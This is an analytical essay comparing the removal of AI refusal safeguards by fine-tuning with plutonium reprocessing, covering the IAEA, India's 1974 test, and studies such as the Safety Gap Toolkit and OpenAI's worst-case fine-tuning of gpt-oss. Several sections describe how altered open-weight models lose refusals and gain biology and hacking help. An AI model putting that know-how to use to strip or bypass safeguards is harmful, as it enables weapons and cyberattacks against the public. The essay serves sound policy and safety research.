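# Removing AI safeguards by fine-tuning, compared with reprocessing spent nuclear fuel

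## Spent reactor fuel and released AI models

Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Fine-tuning trains a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Companies and governments do both for ordinary reasons, but each can also make something shared for harmless use dangerous. A state can build bombs with the plutonium from a reprocessing plant, and someone who fine-tunes an AI model can remove its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

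The comparison interests people who want AI's benefits to spread widely, because governments have been trying to do something similar with nuclear technology since the 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body with its own inspectors, helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use that help to make weapons. Whether a similar system is possible for AI depends a good deal on how fine-tuning and reprocessing work.

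### How a reactor makes plutonium

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. According to the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), only about 0.71 percent is uranium-235, an isotope with the same chemistry but a slightly different mass. Uranium-235 keeps a reactor going because its nucleus usually splits when a slow neutron hits it, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Reactors cooled with ordinary water lose too many neutrons to run on natural uranium, so fuel makers first enrich it, raising the uranium-235 content to as much as 5 percent, according to the IAEA's *Management of Spent Fuel from Nuclear Power Reactors* (2019).

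Plutonium comes from the uranium-238 that makes up the other 95 percent or more of the fuel. When a slow neutron hits a uranium-238 nucleus, the nucleus generally absorbs it instead of splitting, and over the next few days decays in two stages into plutonium-239. Any reactor running on this fuel makes plutonium for as long as it runs, whether or not the operator wants it to. Some of the new plutonium splits, adding to the reactor's heat, and some absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier plutonium isotopes.

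*Spent fuel composition*, from the French physics institute IN2P3, lists what one tonne of spent fuel contains. The fuel comes from a typical French reactor with an electrical output of 1 gigawatt, which uses 23 tonnes a year. The last column below shows the yearly amounts, which are the institute's figures multiplied by 23.

| | Fresh fuel, per tonne | Spent fuel, per tonne | Spent fuel, per year |
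|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 | 965 kg | 941 kg | about 21,600 kg |
| Uranium-235 | 35 kg | 10 kg | about 230 kg |
| Fission products (fragments of split nuclei) | none | about 33 kg | about 760 kg |
| Plutonium | none | almost 10 kg | about 230 kg |
| Other new heavy elements | none | 0.8 kg | about 18 kg |

The listed amounts for spent fuel add up to about 5 kg less than a tonne, mostly because the list leaves out uranium-236, which forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. The fission products weigh more than the 25 kg of uranium-235 that disappeared, and most of the difference comes from plutonium that formed and then split in the reactor. The remaining plutonium includes 5.7 kg of plutonium-239 per tonne of fuel.

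A 1-gigawatt reactor discharges about 230 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA gives a slightly lower figure for the fuel, about 40 assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) a year, containing 20 tonnes of uranium oxide. If plutonium makes up 1 percent of that, the total is 200 kg, or closer to 180 kg after subtracting the weight of the oxygen. For accounting purposes, the IAEA treats 8 kg as the approximate amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, and 230 kg is nearly 29 times that.

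The 1 percent rule holds for the common water-cooled reactors but not for every type. Heavy-water reactors, such as Canada's CANDU design, can run on natural uranium, and their spent fuel typically contains only 0.4 percent plutonium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Processing of Used Nuclear Fuel*. That probably helps explain why IN2P3's worldwide total for 2000 (1,400 tonnes of plutonium in 220,000 tonnes of spent fuel) works out to about 0.6 percent.

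### What reprocessing separates

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb from spent fuel as it comes from the reactor, partly because the plutonium in it is too dilute. A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction that spreads through the material before the material blows apart. Spent fuel is only 1% plutonium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons or slows them down, so the reaction can't spread fast enough however the fuel assemblies are arranged.

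The other reason is radiation. A worker in gloves can safely handle fresh fuel pellets. *Properties of spent reactor fuel*, also from IN2P3, gives the fuel's time in the reactor as about three years, while the IAEA gives a range of three to seven. The fuel looks much the same when it comes out, but its fission products make it lethal to approach without heavy shielding. Operators lower it straight into a deep pool, where the water cools it and absorbs the radiation, and may move it to dry storage later.

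Reprocessing removes both obstacles. Plutonium is a different element from uranium and the fission products, so it can be separated from them chemically. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 react almost identically, so enrichment plants have to exploit their small difference in mass instead. In outline, a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel behind shielding and divides it into uranium, plutonium and a highly radioactive remainder that goes to waste. This concentrates the plutonium already in the fuel, without creating any more, and lets people handle it with far less protection.

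A country can get electricity from a reactor without reprocessing the spent fuel. The IAEA describes two routes for that fuel. In the open fuel cycle, a country stores the fuel and eventually buries it as waste. In the closed cycle, it reprocesses the fuel, uses the recovered material in new fuel, and buries only the high-level waste.

### How a developer makes and releases a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. Developers start with a network that produces nonsense, show it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the weights whenever the output is wrong. Whatever the trained model can do is stored in its weights, which make up a very large file.

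The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. The first is pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of general information but is not yet much use as an assistant. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and pre-training accounts for much of the computing.

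Post-training is all the training after that first large run. The developer may show the model good answers to imitate, or may let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed or that human raters prefer. Refusal training is part of this stage and uses the same two methods, with examples or rewards chosen to teach the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Its effects are stored in the same file of weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate refusal component.

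A finished product usually has further protections around the model. A company can filter out dangerous requests and answers, keep logs, and close accounts. These protections run on the company's computers and are not in the weights, which is why it matters so much how a model is released.

With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's machines. People use it through an app or an interface that lets their own software send it requests, and they never receive the weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines such a model as one that anyone can download and run. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers keep back the training data and much of the code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the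 Binary*). This difference hardly matters for questions of misuse, because the weights are what someone needs to adapt a model.

People who download a model can do several things that users of a hosted model cannot. They can run it on their own computers without being monitored, which is also why hospitals or law firms with confidential files might want one. They can leave out the filters, keep their version when the developer issues a safer one, and pass copies on. Most importantly, they can change the weights. A provider of hosted access can restrict its customers and tighten its safeguards as new risks appear, as Hall notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), but an open-weight developer gives up that control on release. Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already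 downloaded.

Fine-tuning is the usual way to change a model's weights. It works like the original training but on a much smaller scale. Someone runs new examples through the finished model, and the algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the model handles those examples well. The model keeps most of its earlier abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the provider keeps the altered weights on its own machines and can withdraw them.

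Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it or editing the weights directly. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that people have already altered numerous open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Two Chinese companies recently released models with open weights: Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Hall reports that seven of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

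### The IAEA's two tasks

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations an agency that would spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and draw material away from weapons. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened for signature in October 1956. Article II directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose.

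As part of its promotional role, the Agency may arrange supplies of nuclear material and equipment, train scientists and help members find finance. The Statute repeatedly directs it to consider the needs of the "under-developed areas of the world".

Where the safeguards in Article XII of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute apply, the Agency can examine a reactor's design before construction and require the operator to keep records of nuclear material. Its inspectors have access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people. Under a separate provision, the Agency has to approve the means a country uses for reprocessing, which the article calls the "chemical processing of irradiated materials". It can also require the country to deposit any plutonium beyond its stated peaceful needs, to prevent stockpiling. If a country breaks its undertakings and does not correct the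 breach, the Agency can stop assistance and call for the return of what it supplied.

These powers have always covered only the Agency's own projects and cases where the countries concerned ask for them. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, showed how much could happen outside them. Still, the bargain understandably looked workable, since a country could have its electricity without taking the most dangerous step, or could take that step in front of inspectors.

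Both fields use the word "safeguards", but with nearly opposite meanings. IAEA safeguards are accounting and inspection measures. They make it more likely that someone will notice missing plutonium, which is supposed to deter theft or diversion, but they don't make the plutonium any harder to use in a bomb. Model safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, are meant to block the harmful help itself. Someone can remove the refusals from a downloaded model without alerting anyone. The IAEA publishes a glossary of its safeguards terms, partly because some of them have other meanings elsewhere.

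The wish to share AI is much like the wish behind Article II. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in low-resource regions could miss out on AI's benefits without open weights, since so few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open-weight models distribute power and are easier for safety researchers to study, but have greater potential for misuse.

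For people who accept that released models are useful but can be made dangerous, the nuclear approach of supplying reactor fuel widely and monitoring its reprocessing is attractive. Özcan and colleagues propose an earlier control, under which developers would publish weights only after a model has passed a risk assessment suited to its capabilities. Hosted access partly achieves the nuclear arrangement because the provider both supplies the model and polices its use, but customers don't own the model and depend on the provider's continued willingness to serve them. Once the weights are public, nobody has a role like the nuclear inspector's, and creating one would require a step between download and harm that an inspector could detect.

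## India's 1974 test and the argument drawn from it

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion beneath the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had given India as development aid and the United States had supplied with heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. Twelve years later, according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), India was still the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use.

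For its 1974 test, India took used fuel from a reactor it openly owned and extracted the plutonium at a plant it had built nearby. It did this without stealing anything or building a secret reactor. The extraction was the dangerous step, and no outsider had any control over it, even though the site was known.

### The reactor and the reprocessing plant

Canada and India signed the reactor agreement in April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. According to the summary in Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India provided the site, labour and local materials, while Canada paid for the design and manufacture and trained Indian staff. CCNR (1996), a Canadian group that campaigns on nuclear issues, puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million. The reactor could run on natural uranium because it used heavy water, which contains a heavier form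 of hydrogen and absorbs very few neutrons.

CIRUS fits the pattern less well than a power station would, because it was a research reactor. Its design followed that of NRX, which, according to CCNR, Canada had built to make plutonium for American nuclear weapons. By contrast, Cline (1972), in *Memorandum from Ray Cline, Director, Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, judged India's two American power reactors at Tarapur unsuitable for making weapons plutonium and noted that their operators had to shut them down to refuel them. Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time builds up more of the heavier plutonium isotopes, which bomb designers don't want.

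India built its reprocessing plant at Trombay, outside Bombay, on the same site as CIRUS. The plant opened in 1964, according to AERB, the Indian nuclear regulator, and could process about 30 tonnes of fuel a year, according to CCNR. Cline estimated that by February 1972 CIRUS might have made as much as 70 kg of plutonium, and that India could already have separated 50 to 60 kg of it. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per explosive, the separated plutonium would be enough for six or seven explosives.

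The United States knew about the plant. One of its spy satellites photographed Trombay in February 1966, and the picture appears in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). The explosion still surprised Washington. Intelligence agencies could see what India was able to do, but they found its intentions much harder to judge. They had given India a low priority, and in August 1972 they thought the chances that it had decided to test were "roughly even".

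### What India had promised

The American contract limited the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", in the wording that the State Department (1970) sent to its embassy in New Delhi. (American officials later dated this contract to both 1956 and 1960.)

Canada's terms were more detailed but hardly stricter. In February 1960 the Canadian High Commissioner wrote to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru offering up to 100 fuel elements, on the understanding that India would use them, and any plutonium they produced, only for peaceful purposes. India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together. The letter also acknowledged a further difficulty, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*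 (1960). The audit covered only plutonium from Canadian fuel, but the reactor would also hold Indian fuel, and nobody could tell which fuel the plutonium had come from. India could instead offer Canada an equivalent amount at a fair market price, and Canada had the first option on any plutonium that India didn't want to keep.

Canada could buy plutonium only after someone had separated it, so its diplomats must have expected India to reprocess the fuel. They did not try to prevent this.

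Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy in Washington showed this letter to an American official, who told him it meant that Canada had no safeguards. Williamson privately disliked the terms too. He explained a few days later that the 1956 agreement had contained no safeguards to build on. Canada had also feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone, load it with Indian fuel and embarrass Canada when it failed. By that point Canada was deeply committed to the project and had little bargaining power left.

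So neither supplier could send inspectors. They also disagreed with India about what "peaceful" meant. Governments then took seriously the idea of using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals and reservoirs. The United States had offered to carry out such explosions for countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*. India, which had not signed, maintained that such an explosion, conducted underground, would not break any of its commitments.

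The United States rejected that reading in a note delivered in Bombay in November 1970. The note is among the papers attached to Sisco (1972), in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*. American officials argued that the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive is indistinguishable from that of a weapon, and that using CIRUS plutonium in a peaceful explosive would therefore fall outside the heavy-water contract. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, India replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India.

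Both sides therefore knew, well before the test, where they disagreed. On the day of the test, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974) reviewed Indian officials' statements on nuclear policy and found no deception in them. That judgment looks generous now, since India has admitted that it was testing a weapon design (Carnegie Endowment, 2006).

The suppliers also had few ways to punish a breach. According to a legal annex among Sisco's papers, the only step within the nuclear agreements likely to have much effect was withholding enriched uranium from the Tarapur reactors. India might then have refused to pay the $88 million it owed for the reactors and their fuel. Canada suspended nuclear shipments within days of the test and ended cooperation altogether in 1976. Canada and the United States also became founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules for nuclear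 exports, according to NB Media Co-op's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024).

Some of India's other reactors were under inspection. Cline had predicted that India would not use the plutonium from its Canadian-designed power reactors in Rajasthan, because CIRUS could supply a modest test programme without any confrontation over inspections. The plutonium for the 1974 test did come from CIRUS. This counts a little in favour of inspection, although India may have just taken the easier route.

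Canada's and the United States' conditions both depended on India's purpose, which people can dispute indefinitely, whereas whether a country has reprocessed its fuel is much more a matter of fact. In December 1974, CCNR recounts, Canada began requiring customers to get its consent before reprocessing Canadian material. If that rule had applied to India, reprocessing without consent would have been a breach even if India called its explosion peaceful.

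### The argument in five premises

Commentators have often compared AI with nuclear technology in general terms. The narrower argument below, which compares removing safeguards with reprocessing spent fuel, is a reconstruction. None of the writers discussed later in this section hold this position.

1. The product is safe as supplied. Nobody can make a bomb from a power reactor's fresh fuel without a great deal of further work, and a model with refusal training declines to help with one.
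2. The danger is already inside it. Spent fuel contains plutonium, and a model's weights contain whatever dangerous knowledge it picked up in training.
3. One later step frees the danger. Reprocessing separates the plutonium, and safeguard removal stops the model from refusing.
4. That step is hard, visible and seldom needed for ordinary use.
5. Governments can therefore place their controls on that step and let the product itself spread.

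Fine-tuning and reprocessing are physically different, but the argument depends only on each being a step between a useful product and a serious harm.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which combines three separate claims about the step. The fifth is a conclusion, but it also assumes that somebody has the authority to check on the step and stop it. In India's case, the first four premises held reasonably well, although the purpose of NRX raises some doubt about the first. The fifth still failed, because the United States could photograph the plant but had no right to go inside.

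The policy response also depends on which premise fails. If a model is dangerous as released, even with its refusals intact, governments have to act before release. If its weights hold nothing that a malicious user couldn't easily find elsewhere, fine-tuning unlocks no new danger, and controlling it would be a burden with very little benefit. If the third premise fails, people could reach the same harm by several routes, and a government would have to watch all of them.

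### When a step is narrow enough to control

A step can matter this much only if few people take it and nobody can avoid it. The table lists five tests of this condition and the results for India's reprocessing before 1974.

| Test | What it means | Reprocessing in India |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Nobody can cause the harm without taking the step | India could not yet enrich uranium, so it needed separated plutonium |
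| Hard | The step takes money, skill or equipment that most people lack | India had to build a special plant, which took about three years |
| Visible | Outsiders can tell when someone takes the step | A satellite could see the plant, but no foreign inspector could follow the plutonium |
| Done by few | Those who take the step are few enough to watch one by one | A single government programme did it |
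| Seldom needed | People can get nearly all the benefits without the step | Existing power reactors could run without it, but India wanted plutonium for future ones |

Necessity matters most, because a government achieves little by making a step difficult and conspicuous if there is an easy way around it. In 1972 Cline thought India was unlikely to produce kilogram quantities of highly enriched uranium before about 1980. Reprocessing was therefore close to necessary for an Indian bomb at that time, but it might not have stayed so.

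How hard a step is depends on who attempts it. The Trombay plant was manageable for the Indian state but would have been beyond almost any private group. Because the IAEA's system deals with states, it can't rely on difficulty alone and also needs reprocessing to be visible.

Observers also have to be able to see the misuse itself. According to Schneider, the Canadian Atomic Energy Control Board believed in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. An outside observer could have confirmed that the plant was working and still missed such a diversion.

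Reprocessing met the last criterion least well. India planned a series of fast breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and are meant to produce more fuel than they use, so it had a civilian reason to separate plutonium. CCNR argues that this kind of programme gives a country the infrastructure for military work and good cover for it. The Trombay plant has been reprocessing fuel for more than six decades, according to BARC, the research centre there. Inspectors can be suspicious of anyone who takes a step that people seldom need, but when the step has a respectable use, they have to work out what each user intends. The Canadian and American promises had run into trouble over that same question of intent.

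None of these tests has an agreed threshold, and a step can partly pass. They are still more useful than asking whether AI is "like" nuclear technology, which people can debate without learning anything about fine-tuning.

### Objections to nuclear comparisons

Published work does address the broader question of whether nuclear governance is a good model for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as an example for AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a commentary for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons for thinking this is a mistake.

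Horowitz and Kahn first argue that AI is more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every sector, most of them commercial, and isn't itself a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, though they were unsure in mid-2025 whether that risk was real. They add that having more physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier to acquire, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

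This is a good argument against treating all AI as a controlled substance. It has less force against the five premises, which support restricting only one thing that people do to AI. An extremely general technology can still have a dangerous step that is rarely used. However, the objection would apply again if that step turned out to have many uses, because a rule against it would then restrict a great many harmless users.

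Their next and more damaging objection is that AI has no "excludable" input. They argue that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. For nuclear technology, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. AI's closest equivalent is advanced chips, since one company (TSMC) dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from another (ASML). But Horowitz and Kahn point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and note that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. A trained model is also software, which anyone can copy.

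India's history suggests that Horowitz and Kahn draw the contrast too sharply. India had plenty of its own uranium but relied on a foreign design and foreign heavy water for CIRUS. By 1972, according to Cline, it was building two more reactors at Kalpakkam with no foreign assistance and no safeguards, so suppliers had much less to withhold than in 1956. One reader, who claimed to have worked on the non-proliferation agreements of the 1970s and 1980s, went further in a reply beneath the article, arguing that nuclear materials had stopped being excludable long ago, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons. That seems too strong, because nine is a small number after eight decades and the controls probably deserve some of the credit. Nuclear exclusion delayed proliferation, and Horowitz and Kahn think export controls can have roughly the same effect on AI.

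The problem for the reprocessing comparison is that someone who has downloaded a model already has the part that cost the most to make. Any attempt to control fine-tuning must therefore rely on something else that makes it difficult.

The third objection is that having nuclear weapons is close to a yes-or-no matter, since even an old and crude one transforms a country's position. AI gains value by degrees, at least short of some future superintelligence, which Horowitz and Kahn regard as an unproven idea. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, raises a related practical problem. IAEA inspectors can organise their work around fixed amounts of nuclear material, but the equivalent amount of computing would keep changing as algorithms improved. Kamel still finds the nuclear example useful, mainly for its political bargain, which promised countries that gave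 up weapons a share of the peaceful benefits.

Safeguard removal is no exception, because the resulting harm depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, which is a matter of degree. Whether a model refuses is closer to a yes-or-no matter than how capable it is, but an inspector who discovered an altered model would still have to judge how much the alteration mattered.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Krawec observes that critics usually consider whole organisations and technologies when they reject the idea. Krawec instead examines 24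 of the agency's verification tools one at a time, looking for an AI equivalent of each and asking how feasible it would be.

Krawec discusses three in detail. The most feasible is a shared database of public information, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use to collect news reports, scientific papers and commercial announcements about countries' nuclear activities. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers is moderately feasible, since they already publish some information about their models. The least feasible is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear facility lists all its material. Krawec's AI version would list the hardware in a data centre, and it would need an international body with the power to demand the list.

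This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that the differences between AI and plutonium settle the matter. It gives less reason to think that fine-tuning can be controlled, because the tool closest to counting plutonium does worst of the three, and all three examples mainly concern developers and data centres, not people who alter a model after downloading it. Krawec's point that IAEA inspectors never rely on a single source may be more useful here. They compare a state's declarations with their own measurements and with information from elsewhere, so a step can be visible enough to control even if no single instrument detects it reliably.

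Argüello (2025), in *Safety is not Enough*, comes closest to the reprocessing comparison but draws the parallels between AI and nuclear technology differently. Argüello, who chairs a security foundation in Buenos Aires, calls model weights "the fissile core" of AI and warns that they are worse than plutonium in one respect, because anyone can copy them. Argüello still opposes replicating the nuclear safeguards system for AI, partly because that system favored some countries over others.

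If Argüello's comparison is right, publishing a model's weights is like handing over plutonium that has already been separated. The dangerous step has then happened before release, which is the last point at which control is possible. The five premises require weights to be more like spent fuel, which contains plutonium that still has to be separated.

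## Whether the danger is already in the product

Researchers can test fairly directly whether a model's weights are more like spent fuel or separated plutonium by measuring what the model will do before and after removing its refusals.

So far the tests support part of the argument. Released models contain dangerous knowledge, and users can extract it once the refusals are removed. But the argument also assumes that a model is safe as supplied. In hacking, where the evidence is best, that was not true of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, which help with attacks without any modification.

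### Freeing an ability and adding one

A reprocessing plant can only recover plutonium that a reactor has already made, however good its chemistry. A country that wants more has to irradiate more uranium.

Fine-tuning has no such limit, because it works in the same way as the training that produced the model. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a malicious user could fine-tune a model. Anti-refusal training, the counterpart of reprocessing, teaches the model to stop declining requests and leaves its knowledge much as it was. Domain-specific training is more like putting the fuel back in the reactor, because it makes the model better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers.

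The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model. If other people can only unlock abilities the model already has, the developer can find the worst case in advance by removing the refusals itself and testing the result. If they can also add abilities, the worst case depends on how much money, data and skill they have, which the developer has to guess. Wallace and colleagues note that the relevant skills are useful in ordinary science and security work, so someone trying only to make a model more useful could also make it more dangerous.

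The line between adding a capability and drawing out an existing one is blurry. A model that does better after some practice may have learned something new or become better at using what it already knew. Giving a model a web browser doesn't change its weights, but lets it look up facts it lacks. The distinction is easier to make with plutonium because chemists can measure how much they started with.

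### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much dangerous capability refusal training suppressed. It uses "effective dangerous capabilities" to mean the ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, and defines the safety gap as the difference in these capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

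Ideally, they would have put real weapons questions to each model and had experts mark the answers. No such test existed, as far as they knew, and publishing one would have been dangerous. They measured two simpler things instead and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = capability after removal − capability before removal

The researchers measured accuracy with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions. The questions cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but most are harmless in themselves. The researchers recorded which of the four options the model rated most likely, so they got an answer even from a model that tends to refuse. The compliance rate is the share of a separate set of openly harmful questions that the model answers instead of declining.

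Suppose that a small model gets 60 percent of the test right and a large one gets 80 percent, and that each complies with 4 percent of harmful requests before removal and 90 percent afterwards. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Accuracy | Before removal | After removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.024 | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.516 |
| Large model | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.688 |

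Someone who tested only the released versions would conclude that both models were close to harmless and that size hardly mattered.

The real results followed this pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 percent. Effective dangerous capability therefore stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the originals but grew with size in the altered models. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied unusually often even before it was altered. The gap between original and altered versions also widened with size in Alibaba's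 Qwen 2.5 models.

Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' accuracy. This is the best evidence for the comparison with reprocessing, since it means the knowledge was already in the weights and Meta's safety training had only made the models less likely to share it. Removal sometimes made the models worse in other respects, though. Fine-tuning typically lowered their scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in the larger models, whereas editing the weights directly did little damage.

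The measure understates the effect of model size because it doesn't correct for guessing. A model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of a four-option test right, and if it complied with every request, it would score 0.25 for dangerous capability. The usual correction for guessing lowers the smallest Llama model's test score from 55 to 40 percent and the largest's from 85 to 80 percent. On that basis, the largest model knows about twice as much as the smallest, rather than about one and a half times as much.

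A more serious problem is that the measure multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by the rate of compliance on dangerous ones. This assumes that a model is as accurate on the weapons questions it answers as on related harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that the measure will be too high if models are less accurate on the dangerous questions. Choosing the right answer from four options also doesn't show that a model could guide somebody through months of laboratory work. The safety gap is therefore good evidence that refusals conceal knowledge, but much weaker evidence of how much harm that knowledge could do.

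### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Wallace and colleagues looked for the worst case before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. They simulated an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for successful attempts and is better than most attackers could get.

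The researchers first trained the larger, 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Afterwards it refused almost none of them, and it did no worse on a general science test. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist questions, and another for hacking, with 264 "capture the flag" puzzles. In these puzzles, a standard form of training for security professionals, the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

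The comparison was with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology training had a large effect. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser.

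The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. Like every other model tested, it failed all the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

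OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and using the browser. In hacking, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help, and the attempt to add ability mostly failed. These results suggest but don't establish that an attacker can get access to what a model already knows but can't add much to it.

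There are good reasons not to rely on that conclusion. The training data were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model had fairly simple tools. Wallace and colleagues thought that most of its hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. A better base model or much more training might fix these weaknesses.

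OpenAI was also judging whether it could release its own product, and it gave extra weight to whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than models people could already download. The test was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training. The larger problem is that successive developers could each correctly report that their model added only a little risk, while the total risk kept rising. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

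### What more training added to GLM-5.3

A year later Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, showed how much post-training can add. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier. The company attributed all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and new artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in some of this training, the model practised cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding security flaws.

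Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

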